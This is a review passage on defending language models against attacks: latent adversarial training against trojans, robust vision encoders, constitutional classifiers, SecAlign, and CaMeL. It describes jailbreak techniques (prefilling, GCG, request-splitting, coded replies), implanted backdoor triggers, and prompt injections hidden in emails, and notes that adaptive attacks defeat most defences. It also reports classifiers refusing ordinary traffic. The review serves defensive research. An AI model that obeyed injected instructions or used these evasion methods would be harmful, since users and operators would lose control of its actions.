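In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used untargeted latent attacks, which change a model's internal activations, to prepare models for failures that the developer hasn't thought of. They reasoned that a failure may be hard to find by searching through inputs but easy to cause by changing the activations. No real attacker is expected to change the activations directly, and some of these changes correspond to no possible input, so the training also covers states that no attacker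 could produce.

To test this, they implanted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in the input, and then trained the models further without showing them the triggers. On an ImageNet classifier, they measured how much each kind of training improved the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. Against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, training on latent attacks improved the trade-off 68% more than training on pixel attacks did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch in the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature. Training on pixel attacks often left the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

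The advantage was much smaller for text, at about 1% on a classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries. When Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 on desirable replies, latent attacks removed the same trojans better than the alternative with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings even made a trojan more entrenched. The results also depend on which layer the defender attacks. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that scored well, which is harder to do for a failure that nobody has foreseen. They did not test jailbreaks.

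### Steering the activations towards a harmful reply

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the targeted form, with pairs of replies to forbidden requests. One reply in each pair is a refusal and the other is harmful. The attack on the activations lowers

−log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal)),

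so it pushes the model towards the harmful reply and away from the refusal. The defender trains the model on the same formula with the two replies swapped, and adds ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

An invented example shows why the first term matters. To keep it simple, it groups all possible replies into three kinds.

| Activations | Refusal | Harmful reply | Anything else | Loss on the refusal | Targeted loss |
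|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| After an untargeted attack | 2% | 3% | 95% | 3.91 | 3.53 |
| After a targeted attack | 2% | 90% | 8% | 3.91 | 0.13 |

Both attacks raise the loss on the refusal equally, so both succeed as untargeted attacks. But the first leaves the model producing mostly nonsense, and training on that state does little to help it resist a jailbreak. This can happen because a language model, unlike a two-class classifier, has an enormous number of possible replies, and most of the ones that aren't refusals are harmless.

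Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama 3 8B. Training against the untargeted attack, which only tried to prevent a refusal, did less damage to the model's general performance. The resulting model was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most jailbreaks. It was much weaker against prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of text that makes a chosen opening more likely. Both attacks push the model towards complying, so it makes sense that training against that push helps. The comparison is fairly clean because only the simulated attacker's goal changed. However, the targeted attack also kept the untargeted term, so the result supports adding a target to the untargeted goal rather than replacing that goal.

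The next table gives jailbreak success rates on the same model, measured with the StrongREJECT judge. Refusal training is ordinary training on the pairs of replies. The last column adds targeted attacks on the activations and on the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the model's input.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks on activations and embeddings |
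|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the same method produced a more robust model on average than Mazeika and colleagues' training against fixed openings, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The absolute attack success rates depend on the judge, since PAIR's rate against the original Llama 3 was 54.0% with HarmBench's judge and 8.9% with the one used here, but the defences compared similarly under both.

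Developers can use a targeted defence without knowing the exact failure in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with trojans that made them give harmful replies, and trained them on a separate set of harmful texts without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, mostly failed to remove the trojans. With latent attacks added, a model that scored replies for harmlessness rated all five models much higher when the trigger was present, and MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point in nearly every case.

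They also tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from models. One model's score on a test of this knowledge fell from 62.5% to 37.4% after one standard method, and to 26.9% when that method included latent attacks. Guessing would score 25%. But the knowledge was easy to restore. Repeated retraining on just two examples closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the altered model and the original, or 59.9% if the removal had included latent attacks.

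The defence has gaps even against harmful replies. The researchers found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented a question about making a weapon as an interest in history. Because they trained the model to avoid harmful replies, their jailbreak tests can't show whether an attacker could make it answer ordinary questions badly.

### A stable representation of the image

CLIP, the component that reads pictures in many vision-language models, turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who alters the picture has to change this embedding before she can affect the text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore trained CLIP to keep its embedding stable. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ the original, their loss for an image x is

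max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where x′ is any altered image within the budget. The attack pushes the embedding as far as it can from the original one, and the training pulls it back. The formula contains no correct answer and no target, so the defence doesn't depend on what the attacker wants the model to write.

When CLIP is used as a classifier, it compares the image's embedding with an embedding of each label and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much these similarities can differ between the two encoders, and the same inequality holds for any two embeddings, including those of an image before and after an attack. If the original embedding has length 10 and the attack moves it by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1. If the correct label leads all the others by more than 0.2, the attack therefore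 can't make any wrong label win. However, the training doesn't guarantee that the embedding moves by only 0.5, because PGD may miss the change to the image that moves it furthest.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. This aim is narrower because it protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes, and it can distort the rest of the embedding. The table compares the encoders inside LLaVA, a vision-language model that Schlarmann and colleagues did not retrain. Both defences were trained and tested against attacks with a budget of 4 out of 255. Caption scores measure similarity and can exceed 100, while scores for answers to questions about pictures measure accuracy.

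| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked | Exact target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Stable embedding | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 0 of 150 |

The last column gives the results of a targeted attack that tried to make LLaVA write one of six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, for each of 25 pictures. It succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with the defended ones. This was a fairly demanding test, since the attack ran for 10,000 steps and far fewer would have missed many successes. But with the defended encoders, an untargeted attack could still cut the caption score by 60% and the accuracy of the answers by more than half, so the last column alone makes the defence look more complete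 than it is.

The zeros also apply only to attacks that aimed for an exact sentence, which is an unusually demanding target. Schlarmann and colleagues did not report how often an attacker could make LLaVA mention a chosen object, and some of the remaining errors might be useful to an attacker. They searched for those errors in the question-answering test with both untargeted and targeted attacks, much as AutoAttack does for classifiers.

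The training took only about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP had originally needed. The main drawback is lower quality on unaltered pictures, and LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't there. Training with a budget of 2 instead of 4 kept the caption score at 109.9, but the targeted attack then succeeded in 2% of cases at the larger budget. *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, a 2025 follow-up, adds text guidance to the training and reports better robustness on classification tasks that CLIP was not trained for.

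A stable embedding also can't make a model refuse. Without any attack, LLaVA gave harmful replies to 12 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and to 13 with the stable one. A jailbreak picture with a budget of 16 raised these counts to 24 and 15, respectively. The defence removed most of the picture's effect but left the harmful replies that the text alone could produce. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

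### Classifiers for named harms

If the defender can describe the harmful replies, she can check for them directly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It works like this:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
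2. A language model writes many example requests and replies for both lists. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreaks.
3. Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it.
4. If the second classifier's score passes a threshold at any word, the system cuts the reply off.

The constitution defines the target set in words, and the classifiers have to recognise its members. Sharma and colleagues aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field, rather than to block every harmful reply. They argue that a novice needs help with many steps in a row and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time.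 Real steps are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

The first version of the classifiers withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts by invited attackers, who could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers and needed 23.7% more compute to run. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The invited attackers had not tested this version, so the evidence for its robustness comes only from the automated tests.

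Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then found two weaknesses in the design (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to reply in a code that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply. They replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. To save computation, later versions first screen all traffic with a lighter check. In the final version, this check is a probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations, which sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier.

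| System | Attempts by attackers | Serious jailbreaks found | Cost relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

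A serious jailbreak here is one that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The large fall in cost is plausible. If the older design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, the final one adds about 1%. The paper compares the final refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new classifiers.

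The robustness figures are much less certain because so few jailbreaks were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions and payments changed over time. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

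This protection covers only weapons questions. The classifiers do not stop someone who wants the model to insult its users, leak an email or give wrong medical advice, unless the defender adds those cases to the constitution and retrains the classifiers. They may even help an attacker who wants the service to fail. If the attacker hides forbidden text in a document, a user who asks for a summary might get a refusal. The red-teaming could not measure this because it paid participants for getting the model to answer.

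### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

A list of forbidden content doesn't help against prompt injection, because the same action can be fine or harmful depending on who asked for it. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, teach a model this difference. Special markers separate the user's instruction from the data, and the defender builds training examples with three parts:

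- an input x whose data contains an injected instruction;
- a good reply y₊, which does what the user asked;
- a bad reply y₋, which does what the injection asked.

An earlier method, StruQ, only raised the probability of the good reply by lowering −log P(y₊ | x). Chen and colleagues point out that this is nearly enough for a classifier, whose few classes compete for the same probability, but not for a language model. They therefore use preference optimisation. With P₀ as the probability before training, one common form of the loss is

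log(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log(P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)).

Suppose training doubles the probability of the good reply. If the bad reply also becomes twice as likely, d is 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. If the bad reply instead becomes one-tenth as likely, d is log 20, or about 3, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.05. StruQ's loss would be the same in both cases. Like the targeted latent attacks, this training works on a specific wrong output as well as the right one.

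Chen and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access. Handwritten injections never succeeded, and computer-optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at most a quarter of the rate against StruQ. The model stayed about as useful as before. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied an improved version of the defence to a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. It reports that the attacker's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, which is unusual for a defence, and the largest loss on a set of general tests was 2.0 percentage points.

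These tests count an attack as successful if the model follows the injected instruction. A message that contains no instruction but states a false price could still lead to a wrong answer, and SecAlign gives the model no way to detect that the price is false. The threat model also excludes users who write harmful requests themselves, since it assumes the user's instruction is benign.

The low success rates may also not last. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) exploits the model's architecture to attack prompt-injection defences based on fine-tuning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found every one vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only a filter in the surrounding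 software held. That filter's task was easier than most because it guarded particular secrets, and software can check for a known secret without judging what a reply means.

### Restricting what untrusted data can cause

The surrounding software can also control an agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any harmful action, even if it fools the model.

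CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers proposed in 2025, is an example. It uses two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Suppose Carla asks her agent to find the delivery address in Ana's email and send it to Ben.

1. The planning model sees Carla's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Ben.
2. The reading model gets the email and returns the address. It can't use any tools.
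3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks whether the rules allow data from that origin to be used in that way.

If Ana's email also contains an instruction to forward the server-room code, the planning model never reads that instruction, and the reading model can't send anything, however persuasive the instruction is. The defence treats both models as black boxes, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, so it doesn't depend on training them to resist such instructions.

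*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. The simpler defences were limiting the agent to the tools its task seems to need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. Some loss of utility is built into CaMeL's approach, because an agent that has to settle its plan before it reads anything will struggle with a request such as "do whatever this email asks". The design patterns deliberately exclude agents that can carry out arbitrary tasks.

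The protection also depends on the interpreter and its rules. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. Rules that are too loose will also let through an action the attacker wants.

Even with a perfect interpreter and perfect rules, the reading model can still return something false. Ana's email might make it report the wrong address, and the program would then send to Ben as planned. If Carla asks only for a summary, the email might make the model write that tomorrow's meeting has been cancelled. A check on actions would not block this, because no tool has done anything forbidden, and Carla would miss the meeting. The same applies to the hotel listing that contains an instruction for an agent to recommend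 the hotel. To prevent these failures, the defender would have to make the reading model more reliable, for example with training like SecAlign's, but it would again be uncertain how long that training would remain effective.
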